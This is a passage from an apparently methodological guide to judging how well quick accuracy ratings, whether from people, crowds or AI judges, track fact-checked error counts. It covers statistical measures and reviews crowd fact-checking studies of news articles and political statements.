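
The fitted line's results probably overstate its accuracy on other texts, because it was tested on the same six texts used to fit it, which guarantees a mean difference of zero. If another group of raters judged similar texts 0.3 points more leniently, the line would estimate 4.3 fewer errors for every text, since each rating point corresponds to 14.4 errors. Lin's coefficient would fall from 0.99 to 0.87, and the estimate for the best text would be negative.

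Calibration can't make up for a weak correlation. If the correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.99, with the same spread of errors, the limits of agreement would be about ±14 errors, while the average text has only 13. Ratings like these could still help to choose which texts to check first, but they couldn't give a useful error count for any single text.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), human and AI scores differed in value but mostly kept the same order across quality measures. The paper recommends calibrating the AI's scores to the human ones, but only where the human scores are reproducible. The comparison used averages, and the paper warns that agreement on individual conversations would be lower.

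### Yes-or-no decisions

An editor may only need to decide whether to publish a text, without knowing how many errors it has. Suppose a text with ten or more errors is unacceptable, which is true of three of the six texts. The editor rejects every text rated below some cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of unacceptable texts that the editor rejects, and specificity is the share of acceptable texts that the editor accepts.

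With a cut-off at 4, the midpoint of the scale, the editor accepts all six texts, so specificity is 100% and sensitivity is 0%. With a cut-off at 5.8, both are 100%. The ratings can therefore separate the accurate texts from the inaccurate ones, but only if the editor knows where to put the cut-off.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the ratings separate unacceptable texts from acceptable ones, without requiring a choice of cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of acceptable texts rejected, for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unacceptable text has a lower rating than a randomly chosen acceptable one, counting ties as half. Random ratings would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The six texts form nine such pairs, and the unacceptable text has the lower rating in all of them, so the AUC is 1. With the whole-number ratings,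 two pairs are tied, so the AUC is 0.89.

Ratings with an AUC of 1 can therefore still have a sensitivity of zero at a badly chosen cut-off. A study that reports only the AUC has shown that a good cut-off may exist but has not identified one. Researchers should choose the cut-off on one set of texts and report sensitivity and specificity on another.

The best cut-off depends on how common unacceptable texts are and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are unacceptable, and an editor sends every text below the cut-off to a fact-checker:

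| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unacceptable texts missed | Acceptable texts checked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80% | 90% | 20 | 90 |
| Higher | 95% | 70% | 5 | 270 |

The higher cut-off catches 15 more unacceptable texts but also leads to 180 more needless checks. It is worth using if missing one unacceptable text is worse than doing 12 needless fact-checks. Even at the lower cut-off, more than half of the 170 texts sent for checking are acceptable.

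Some studies compare yes-or-no judgements with an expert's but report only an agreement coefficient. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), trained crowd workers judged whether each sentence of a news summary was factual. The majority judgement of three workers agreed with one expert's at a kappa of 0.86, on 201 sentences from 20 summaries. This agreement is strong, but kappa doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements were missed errors or false alarms. The researchers also tried Likert ratings of whole summaries in a pilot, but dropped them because agreement was lower and the ratings didn't show where the errors were.

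### Errors with a location

The 2020 shared task asked for lists of errors, so its organisers needed a rule for deciding when two people or programs had found the same one. Reiter and Thomson planned to compare each reported mistake with the reference list in this order:

1. Look for a reference mistake with exactly the same position and category.
2. If there is none, look for one with the same category and as much overlap in position as possible.
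3. If there is none, accept an overlapping mistake with a different category.
4. Otherwise, count the reported mistake as not found.

One example uses a two-sentence text, which says that Denver beat the Miami Heat on Thursday and that Jamal Murray had "a game-high 30 points". The reference list identifies three mistakes in the text: "Miami Heat", "Thursday" and "game-high". An imaginary submission reports four. "Thursday" matches the list exactly, and "the Miami Heat" differs only by "the". The submission labels "a game-high" a wrong number, while the reference list labels it a wrong word, and "Jamal Murray" isn't on the list.

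Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of reference mistakes that a submission finds. Precision is the share of reported mistakes that are on the reference list. If we ignore categories, the submission has a recall of 3/3 and a precision of 3/4. We can't calculate specificity here, because nobody can count the places where a text could have had an error but didn't.

The test set had 30 stories with 622 mistakes. The first two columns of figures come from Thomson and Reiter, and the last is an estimate of how many mistakes each submission reported in total, calculated as recall × 622 / precision:

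| Submission | Recall | Precision | Mistakes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one annotator | 0.841 | 0.879 | 595 |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 0.691 | 0.756 | 569 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.523 | 0.494 | 659 |
| Laval University, software only | 0.503 | 0.334 | 937 |
| Eurecom | 0.080 | 0.311 | 160 |

Laval's result depended heavily on the human annotator. The software missed half of the real errors, and two thirds of the passages it highlighted weren't errors. One person using the software found 84% of the errors, about as many as a single annotator finds under the full protocol.

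The last column shows a weakness of every method that gives only a total, including ratings. The Japanese institute's program reported 659 mistakes, closer to the true 622 than the 569 from Charles and Pompeu Fabra. But about half of its reports were wrong, and it missed almost half of the real errors. The total was close because the false alarms roughly offset the misses. A rater could likewise reach a suitable rating by objecting to true statements and overlooking false ones.

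Recall also varied widely by type of error. The Laval annotator found 92% of wrong names and 86% of wrong numbers, but only 68% of wrong words and 24% of uncheckable claims. None of the programs found any context errors, which are true statements that mislead. Thomson and Reiter found that only 27 of the 84 mistakes missed by every program were simple, such as giving a player someone else's statistics. Another 26 involved comparing two teams, as in a claim that the Nets had a quick start, "out-scoring the Kings 28-28".

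The scoring counted any overlap as a match. When Thomson and Reiter scored each word separately, Laval's recall fell from 0.841 to 0.668. The looser rule is more relevant to a comparison with ratings, which depends on how many errors a text has, not exactly which words they cover.

Thomson and colleagues doubt that people can rate the overall accuracy of a long text with many different errors, and think rating scales work better for short texts.

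### Comparing texts, comparing systems

With several systems writing about the same games, there are at least four ways to correlate ratings with error counts. Here are invented results for two systems and three games:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: errors | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| System A: rating | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| System B: errors | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| System B: rating | 4 | 3 | 4 |

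- Pooling all six texts gives a correlation of 0.88.
- Calculating a correlation for each system and averaging the two gives 0.
- Calculating a correlation for each game and averaging the three gives 1.
- Averaging each system's errors and ratings first, then correlating the averages, gives 1.

The ratings can tell a text by System A from a text by System B, but they can't tell a better text from a worse one by the same system. The pooled correlation of 0.88 comes entirely from the gap between the two systems. (The two perfect correlations mean very little here, because any two points lie on a straight line.)

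The same thing happens with real data. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared four automatic measures of translation quality with a checklist of whether the message got across. Across about 56,000 outputs from ten systems, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.53, but within each of the two strongest systems they were close to zero. Each system had about 5,600 outputs, so chance can't explain the drop.

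*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* found a similar pattern when it compared automatic measures of factuality with human annotations of factual errors in 2,250 summaries. One measure, FEQA, seemed to rise with factuality when the researchers pooled all the summaries, but it hardly rose within the output of any one system. They therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the differences between systems and datasets, and FEQA's was 0.00. The simplest way to do this with ratings is to subtract each system's average rating from its ratings and its average error count from its error counts, then correlate the remainders.

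A pooled correlation can be appropriate when an editor receives texts from many unknown sources, because recognising the output of a bad system is useful. It is misleading when all the texts will come from one system, such as when a developer wants to know which of a chatbot's answers need checking.

Gao and colleagues compared these four levels for each of the three correlation coefficients, using 32 automatic scorers on 30 sets of human judgements. Both the level and the coefficient affected which scorers ranked best, but the level mattered more. Pooled Pearson correlations gave the most stable results. When they split the data in half and ranked the scorers on each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.49 for Kendall's tau on system averages.

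Gao and colleagues conclude that pooled Pearson correlation is the best measure overall, but its stability is a weak argument for it. Large differences between systems show up in both halves of the data, so a scorer that only recognises bad systems will still get a stable result. They also mention earlier work showing that pooling can be unfair.

A different problem with system averages is that there are usually very few of them. Ratings unrelated to accuracy have a one in six chance of putting three systems in the right order, a one in 24 chance with four systems, and a one in 120 chance with five. Pearson's r can also be high by chance. If the averages are normally distributed noise, r will exceed 0.9 for three systems about one time in seven.

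One very bad system can also produce a high correlation, just as one terrible text can. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outlying systems could completely change conclusions about some automatic measures of translation quality. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), this is why translation researchers switched from Pearson's r to pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems ranked in the right order. With this measure, an outlier can affect only the pairs that include it.

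### A narrow range of quality

In the worked example, the six texts are rated from 4.9 to 6.5. If noise moved each rating up or down by 0.3, the best and worst texts would still be far apart, but the three best, rated 6.5, 6.2 and 6.0, could easily end up in the wrong order.

Ratings correlate much less with accuracy when the texts are similar in accuracy, because even equally good raters find them harder to tell apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.80 across a varied set of texts. In a set where accuracy varies half as much and the noise in the ratings stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.55. If accuracy varies a quarter as much, it falls to 0.32.

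Mathur and colleagues report that, across a large group of translation systems, the best automatic measures had correlations with human judgements as high as 0.9. But the correlations dropped markedly among the few best systems, which are the ones developers usually want to compare.

Correlations from studies with different texts are therefore hard to compare. A study can get a high correlation by including a few very inaccurate texts, and ratings that tracked error counts well on the error-filled basketball stories of 2020 might not do so on newer texts with one or two errors each. Reporting the standard deviation of the error counts beside the correlation shows how much the texts varied in accuracy. Noise in the fact-checks also lowers the correlation, as the next section explains.

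### When the people disagree

Elangovan and colleagues show that a single overall figure can be misleading when researchers judge a correlation by comparing it with the agreement among people. Researchers often make this comparison because a quick method that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other seems good enough to replace an expert.

One of their datasets has about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet did the same task 20 times, and the researchers compared its most frequent answer with the majority of the people. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

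| Sentence pairs | Share of data | Among people | Model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to do slightly better than the people, but it is ahead only where they disagreed. It did clearly worse than they did where all five gave the same answer, which is where a mistake is easiest to recognise.

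Elangovan and colleagues show with a simulation that random labels can seem to agree well with human labels on disputed items. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but a coin toss always matches one of them and so agrees with half of their labels.

The table exaggerates the model's shortfall. The researchers selected the items in the second row because all five people agreed on them, so their agreement had to be 1.00. A sixth person wouldn't have matched the other five every time either. In the last row, the selection puts the people at a disadvantage. The overall comparison is also uneven, because it compares agreement with a majority vote, which is less noisy, to agreement between individuals.

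For a fairer test with three fact-checkers, researchers can set one aside, use the texts on which the other two agree, and see whether the ratings or the third fact-checker's verdicts are closer to the agreed verdicts. They can then repeat this with each of the other fact-checkers set aside. This is fairer because the ratings and the excluded fact-checker are compared with the same reference on the same texts, and neither influenced which texts were selected.

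Splitting the results by how much the experts agreed can also lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the statistic. Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large rate the coherence of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. Its alpha with the median of three experts was 0.49 overall but 0.35 on summaries where the experts agreed completely, while the Spearman correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.62. This is probably because people agree most often on very good and very bad texts, which the model ranked more accurately but rated too close to the middle of the scale. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, though the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

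Who rates a text can matter more than how well the raters agree. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both three experts and five crowd workers had rated. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the AI judge's scores did.

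The experts in that dataset gave ratings but didn't fact-check, so the result doesn't show which group was right about accuracy. But it means that a good correlation with one group of raters is weak evidence of a good correlation with another. A validation study should use the same kind of raters as the project that will rely on its results.

### Which measure for which question

| Practical question | Suitable measure |
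|---|---|
| Which of these texts is the most accurate? | Kendall's tau-b or pairwise accuracy, within one system if all the texts come from one |
| Do equal steps in rating mean equal steps in errors? | Pearson's r, with a plot to reveal curves and outliers |
| How many errors does this text have? | Limits of agreement and Lin's coefficient, after calibration on other texts |
| Could ratings separate acceptable texts from unacceptable ones? | Area under the curve |
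| Should this text be published? | Sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off chosen on other texts |
| Where are the errors? | Recall and precision, which need marked errors and not ratings |
| Which system makes fewer errors? | Pairwise accuracy across many systems |
| Can ratings replace one of several fact-checkers? | Any of these measures, calculated for the ratings and for a left-out fact-checker on the same texts |

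## Averaging many raters, and what crowd studies found

If ratings correlate weakly with fact-checks, the raters may be misjudging the texts, or there may be too few raters. Two formulas from psychological testing help distinguish these cases. One gives the reliability of an average of several ratings, and the other the correlation to expect when both the ratings and the fact-check are noisy. Most studies of averaging have used news articles or politicians' statements, and the best-known one concluded that a small crowd of untrained people can match professional fact-checkers.

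### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose a rating is the sum of a score that all raters have in common and one rater's own noise. Call the variance of the common score across texts T and the variance of the noise E. The correlation between two raters, which is also the reliability of a single rating, is then

r = T / (T + E)

Averaging k ratings leaves T unchanged and divides E by k, as long as each rater's noise is independent of the others'. The reliability of the average is therefore T / (T + E/k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k and dividing both by T + E gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

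reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.10, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of about 0.53 (1.0/1.9), and the average of 26 ratings has a reliability of about 0.74 (2.6/3.5).

| Reliability of one rating | 5 raters | 10 raters | 26 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
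| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The first few raters help the most. In the top row, going from one rater to ten adds 0.43, but the next ten add only 0.16, and reaching 0.90 takes 81 raters.

The formula works well on real ratings. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues had crowd workers search for evidence about news articles and rate how misleading the articles were. Two workers' ratings correlated at 0.47 on average. For two groups of 18 workers, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.94 between the group averages, which is what the researchers found.

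A reliability of 0.94 doesn't mean that the average is right, because the common score includes any error that all the raters share.

### What noise does to a correlation

Independent noise doesn't change how ratings and fact-checks vary together, but it spreads out each set of scores, which lowers the correlation between them. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = correlation without noise × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of fact-check)

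Suppose the correlation without noise is 0.80. If the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.53 and a single fact-checker has a reliability of 0.62, the observed correlation will be about 0.46. Using 26 raters raises it to 0.54. Also averaging three fact-checkers raises the reliability of the fact-check to 0.83 and the observed correlation to 0.63, although the individual raters judge no better than before.

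Noise in the fact-check also limits the correlation, which can't exceed the square root of the fact-check's reliability even if the ratings have no errors. If a single fact-checker's reliability is 0.62, the maximum correlation is 0.79 with one fact-checker and 0.91 with the average of three.

This makes "as good as a fact-checker" an easier standard than it sounds. Two fact-checkers with a reliability of 0.62 correlate at only 0.62, because both are noisy. A very large crowd's average rating has almost no noise, so it can correlate with a single fact-checker at 0.62 even if it correlates with the fact-checkers' average at only 0.79. A crowd can therefore agree with a fact-checker as well as another fact-checker does, yet be consistently wrong about some texts that fact-checkers as a group get right.

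### When correcting for noise misleads

Researchers can also use the attenuation formula in reverse. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without noise. This helps them decide whether to hire more raters. If the corrected correlation is 0.90, more raters will help, but if it is 0.50, the project needs a different task or different people.

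The corrected correlation doesn't describe the ratings researchers actually have. A project that can afford only three raters per text will get the lower, uncorrected correlation.

Correction is also unstable when reliability is low. Suppose single ratings correlate at 0.25 with a fact-check that has a reliability of 0.62. The corrected correlation is 1.00 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.10, but 0.82 if their reliability is 0.15. A small study can easily get the reliability wrong by that much, and the corrected correlation sometimes comes out above 1.

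The most serious problem is error that raters and fact-checkers share, such as when both find the same mistaken web page. Suppose true accuracy and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and separate noise adds a variance of 2 to the ratings and 1 to the fact-check. The observed correlation is then 2/√(4 × 3), or 0.58, and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.67. Correcting for unreliability gives a correlation of exactly 1, so the ratings seem perfect apart from noise. But even the average of an unlimited crowd would correlate with true accuracy at only 0.71.

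Errors that only the raters share lower the corrected correlation, as they should, so they are less of a problem here. Errors that only the fact-checkers share also lower it, but this makes the ratings look worse than they are.

### Rating 207 news articles by their headlines

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* tested crowds on 207 articles from a set of 796 that Facebook supplied. Facebook's software had favoured articles that were widely shared, covered civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be false or misleading. The researchers removed 299 articles that made no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence and 34 with dead links, then picked the 207 at random from the rest.

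Three freelance fact-checkers read every article in full and spent up to 30 minutes researching it. The crowd was 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Half also saw the publisher's web address.

Both groups used seven-point scales to answer the same seven questions about each article, such as whether it was true, reliable and unbiased. The researchers averaged the seven answers into one accuracy score. Both groups also classified each article as true, misleading or false, or answered "not sure".

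The fact-checkers often disagreed. Their accuracy scores correlated at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.53 to 0.81 across pairs. All three chose the same category for only 49.3% of the articles, and Fleiss' kappa for the categories was 0.38. The researchers had discussed the disagreements on 20 trial articles with the fact-checkers and concluded that these were reasoned differences of opinion rather than sloppy work.

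To see how crowd size mattered, the researchers drew equal numbers of Democrats' and Republicans' ratings for each article, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the three fact-checkers' average ratings. They did this 1,000 times for each crowd size. With eight raters who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.58, which was not significantly different from the 0.62 between fact-checkers. With 22 raters, it was 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' 0.62. When raters did not see the publisher, it took 12 of them to reach 0.57.

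Finding no significant difference between the crowd and the benchmark doesn't show that they are equal. The 95% interval for eight raters runs from 0.51 to 0.65, so the crowd could have been as much as 0.11 below the benchmark. Ruling that out requires an equivalence test, which the next section covers.

The researchers also tested whether crowd scores could separate articles that most fact-checkers called true from the rest. With 26 raters, the area under the curve was 0.86 when raters saw the publisher and 0.83 when they didn't. The area was between 0.90 and 0.92 for the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the other 105. With a cut-off chosen on other articles, the crowd correctly classified 82.6% of the unanimous articles and 74.2% of those on which fact-checkers disagreed.

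Raters with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did Democrats and people who did well on a test of analytical thinking. Using only the better half of raters didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to reach 0.62. The average of a small crowd is noisier, so careful selection of raters matters most when a project can use only a few.

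### Rechecking the headline result

The 0.66 and 0.62 aren't directly comparable, because the researchers correlated the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers but correlated the fact-checkers with each other in pairs. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so correlations with it tend to be higher.

The two formulas show how much difference this makes. If one fact-checker has a reliability of 0.62, the average of three has a reliability of 0.83. Replacing the average with one fact-checker therefore multiplies any correlation by √(0.62/0.83), or 0.864:

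| | With the average of three fact-checkers | With one fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd of 8 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Crowd of 22 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Another fact-checker | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The published figures are the two crowd results in the first column and the 0.62 in the second. In each column, the crowd does worse than a fact-checker.

A figure in the paper's supplement makes the fair comparison by correlating the crowd with single fact-checkers. According to Resnick and colleagues, this correlation is lower than the fact-checkers' correlation with each other, and even the average of 50 raters falls slightly short. This agrees with the calculation. The crowd did not do better than one fact-checker, but it came close, which is impressive for people who spent half a minute on a headline.

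Much larger crowds probably wouldn't have changed this. Fitting the Spearman-Brown formula to the published correlations for 8 and 22 raters suggests that a crowd's correlation with the average of three fact-checkers would level off at about 0.72, which is only as high as one more fact-checker's would be. Correcting for the remaining noise in the fact-checkers' average raises the crowd's figure to about 0.79.

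Four journalists also researched the articles, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.67. Their average correlated at 0.81 with the average of the three fact-checkers, or about 0.94 after the same correction for noise, much higher than the crowd's corrected correlation. So the two groups of experts agreed almost as closely as the noise in their scores allowed, while the crowd differed from the experts in ways that more raters wouldn't fix.

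The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on political and other articles. The paper describes the crowd as doing particularly well on political news, but the benchmark there was lower because the fact-checkers agreed less with each other (0.56, compared with 0.69 for other articles).

### More evidence for the raters

Resnick and colleagues had new raters judge nearly all the same articles, plus 163 from another study, 368 in all. The raters opened each full article and scored it from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). One group only read the article. A second group also had to search for evidence and paste a link to the best page they found. A third group reviewed links from the second group instead of searching. Each group gave each article 54 ratings, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

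The four journalists also searched for evidence. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers correlated every panel's ratings, whether from journalists or crowd workers, with those of one journalist who wasn't on the panel. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65. The correlation rose to 0.70 for the average of two journalists and 0.73 for the average of three.

The fourth column in this table is a projection, found by dividing the third column by the square root of the second:

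| Raters' task | Reliability of one rating | One rater with one journalist | Very large crowd with one journalist | Raters needed to match 1, 2 and 3 journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 8; over 54; over 54 |
| Read it and review others' links | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 4; 14; over 54 |
| Read it and search | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 4; 8; 16 |

Reviewing links made individual raters more consistent than searching did, but large crowds did better when raters searched for themselves. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who looked at the same links made the same mistakes. The projected limits fit that explanation. Reviewing links reduced the raters' noise but left more shared error, which is the only error that matters in a large crowd.

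The projected limit for the headline study was about 0.62 against one fact-checker, compared with 0.71 here for raters who read the whole article. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions and used different experts, but it suggests that giving raters more evidence can improve agreement with experts beyond what adding raters can. The extra evidence doesn't have to cost more. Workers earned $0.50 per article for reading and $1 for searching, so eight readers or four searchers could match one journalist for $4.

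There are two reasons to be cautious about the result for searching. Only 28% of the workers assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned to read, so the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with. The journalists and the searchers may also have found the same web pages. If a page was wrong, both groups would have made the same mistake, which would have raised the correlation between their ratings.

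Political views also made a large difference. Among raters who only read the article, four liberals were enough to match one journalist, but 18 conservatives were not. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether bias or differences in expertise caused this, or which group was closer to the truth. Searching raised the correlation between the liberal and conservative averages from 0.82 to 0.88.

### Fresh articles from unreliable sites

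The other 163 articles came from a study with a less favourable result. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) collected 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites and had professional fact-checkers and ordinary Americans judge them within 72 hours of publication. About 90 ordinary people rated each article.

*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. When a crowd's most common answer was taken as its verdict, crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68% on a set of articles where the professional benchmark was 69.4%.

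Resnick and colleagues note that, with only 135 articles, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about eight points. The benchmark was slightly uneven here too, because the crowd was compared with the verdict of all the fact-checkers, while each fact-checker was compared with the verdict of a smaller group. That probably made the fact-checkers look a little worse than they were, although the rule for breaking ties could have had the opposite effect.

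Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons why their crowd did worse than the one in the headline study: the choice of articles, the timing, and the use of full articles instead of headlines. The third seems unlikely, because raters in the later study did better with the full article than raters had done with only the headline.

The choice of articles clearly matters. In the headline study, crowds did substantially better on a previously published set of headlines picked by researchers than on Facebook's articles. Articles from low-quality sites are harder for everyone to rate. When Resnick and colleagues looked at 98 of them separately, two journalists' ratings correlated at only 0.47, and it took 17 people who had read the article to match one journalist. Since a crowd could still match a journalist on these harder articles, the choice of articles doesn't fully explain why Godel and colleagues'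 crowds fell short.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Resnick and colleagues collected their ratings weeks or months after publication, when other outlets had had time to report on or debunk the same claims. Raters who judge an article within three days often have no such coverage to consult. Nobody has tested this directly by having similar crowds rate the same articles early and late.

The title *A Modest Ox* refers to a famous example of averaging, in which visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. Sanderson and Tucker point out that, unlike the ox, false stories are written to be believed. A good hoax therefore creates the shared error in the formulas, which averaging does not remove.

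### Journalists and scientists as the reference

A crowd can also match one kind of expert better than another. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 49 students from journalism and media schools and 26 Upwork freelancers rated the credibility of 50 articles about climate and the environment on a scale from 1 to 5. Three climate scientists and three journalists rated the same articles.

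With 15 raters, the crowd's average correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average but only 0.72 with the scientists'. Using 25 raters didn't improve the correlation with the scientists, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Two freelancers agreed at an alpha of 0.48, which implies a reliability of about 0.93 for the average of 15 raters and 0.96 for the average of 25, so adding raters could remove very little noise.

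Noise in the scientists' ratings doesn't explain the gap either. Their alpha was 0.75, which makes the reliability of their average about 0.90. Correcting for noise in both groups' ratings raises the freelancers' correlation with the scientists from 0.73 to only about 0.80. The same correction raises their correlation with the journalists from 0.89 to about 0.95.

The experts' written explanations suggest a reason. Scientists mostly considered whether the article's claims were accurate and whether it gave evidence for them, while journalists put more weight on the publication's reputation. An ordinary reader can judge a newspaper's reputation much more easily than a claim about ocean temperatures. If the crowd relied on reputation, it would agree with the journalists whether or not it noticed errors in the text. The scientists are therefore the more relevant reference for ratings meant to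 track factual errors.

*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) says the crowd in this study correlated less well with the scientists than the journalists did. But the difference is small (0.73 for the freelancers and 0.77 for the journalists), and with 50 articles it could easily be due to chance. Both groups differed from the scientists, and it isn't clear that the journalists differed less.

### Political statements on three scales

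Individual raters agreed much less when they judged statements by politicians. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) used 120 American statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had graded on six levels, and 60 Australian ones that the broadcaster ABC had graded on three. Crowd workers in the United States had to support each judgement with a web page, which they found using a search engine that hid the original fact-checks. Separate groups used a three-level scale, a six-level scale or a slider from 0 to 100, and ten workers judged each statement on each scale.

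Alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 for every scale and both sets of statements. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten workers would have a reliability of roughly 0.41 to 0.60. Even if the workers shared no errors, their average could therefore correlate with a perfect fact-check at no more than 0.64 to 0.77.

Roitero and colleagues compared the averages from different scales and found correlations of about 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones. They took this as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales, but noise would lower the correlations to about 0.41 to 0.60 even if all three scales measured exactly the same thing. The results therefore give little reason to prefer one scale over another, although more workers failed the quality checks with the slider (22%) than with three levels (12%).

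The method of combining the judgements mattered more. The mean matched the experts' judgements better than the median or the most common answer. Suppose four workers call one statement a lie and six call it false, while six call another false and four call it true. The median and the most common answer are "false" for both statements, but the mean is closer to "true" for the second.

Even with the mean, workers barely distinguished PolitiFact's two lowest grades, "false" and "pants on fire". When Roitero and colleagues merged the six grades into two, the average crowd score differed significantly between the true and false groups on every scale. They concluded that the crowd could tell true statements from false ones with good accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from having 60 statements in each group instead of 20, which makes any difference easier to detect. A significant difference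 between group averages also doesn't show how many individual statements the crowd got right.

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021), workers rated the same 180 statements for overall truthfulness and for seven separate qualities, including correctness, completeness and neutrality. The paper reports good agreement with the experts on overall truthfulness. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis revised in 2025, concludes from a series of such experiments that judgements by non-experts "often align with those of experts" and improve as workers gain experience. Several of these experiments use the same statements, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies.

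The literature review *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* finds strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers across many study designs. In another review, *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media*, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) conclude that community efforts are valuable but can't replace professional fact-checkers. These conclusions can both be right, because a strong correlation is enough to decide which articles to check first but not which are false.

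### From headlines to long machine-written texts

The two formulas apply equally well to machine-written text, but the correlations from news studies probably don't. In the headline study, both groups judged an article's central claim, and the researchers had removed articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim. A 300-word basketball story can contain 20 errors and no central claim, so raters have to notice the errors and then decide how much each one matters. People can differ on both.

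News articles also give raters more clues than a chatbot's answers do. Articles range from hoaxes to careful reporting, and a reader can often tell them apart by the tone or the publisher. In the headline study, naming the publisher raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.06. The accuracy score included questions about whether the article was objective and unbiased, so raters could agree with the fact-checkers partly by judging its tone. A chatbot's answers all come from the same source and sound much alike, whether they are right or wrong.

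Correlations also fall when texts are similar in accuracy, and texts from one system usually vary less in accuracy than news articles do. In the headline study, halving the variation in accuracy without reducing the crowd's shared error would lower the noise-corrected correlation from 0.79 to 0.54, and adding raters would not raise it.

The shared error could well be larger for machine-written text, too. The researchers describe most of the headlines in their study as implausible, which gives readers some reason to doubt them. Errors in machine-written text are often plausible, like the sentence in which the Warriors outscored the Nuggets at the end of a game they lost.

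Searching for evidence may also help less. A rater who searches for a news story that has circulated for months may find an article debunking it, but nobody has written about a new chatbot answer. The rater has to look up its statements one by one, which takes too long for a quick rating. In this respect, new machine-written text resembles the fresh articles on which Godel and colleagues' crowds did badly.

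Expert verdicts may be a better reference for machine-written text, because they should be less noisy where fact-checkers can use something like a game's official record. Less noise in the verdicts raises the highest correlation that quick ratings can reach with them.

The direct evidence on machine-written text is less encouraging than the news studies. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers ranked three writing styles in the opposite order from the careful check. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, average ratings had a correlation of only −0.39 with errors. Because their raters agreed so little, a larger group would probably have done somewhat better. But many of the errors were missed by every annotator, and more annotators of the same kind would probably have missed most of those too.

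## How many texts and raters, and which analysis

The correlation of −0.39 between ratings and errors in medical answers is an estimate from one sample of texts, and another sample would have given a different figure. How much the figure varies between samples depends mostly on the number of texts, and researchers can estimate this variation before paying for any fact-checks.

### How precise a correlation is

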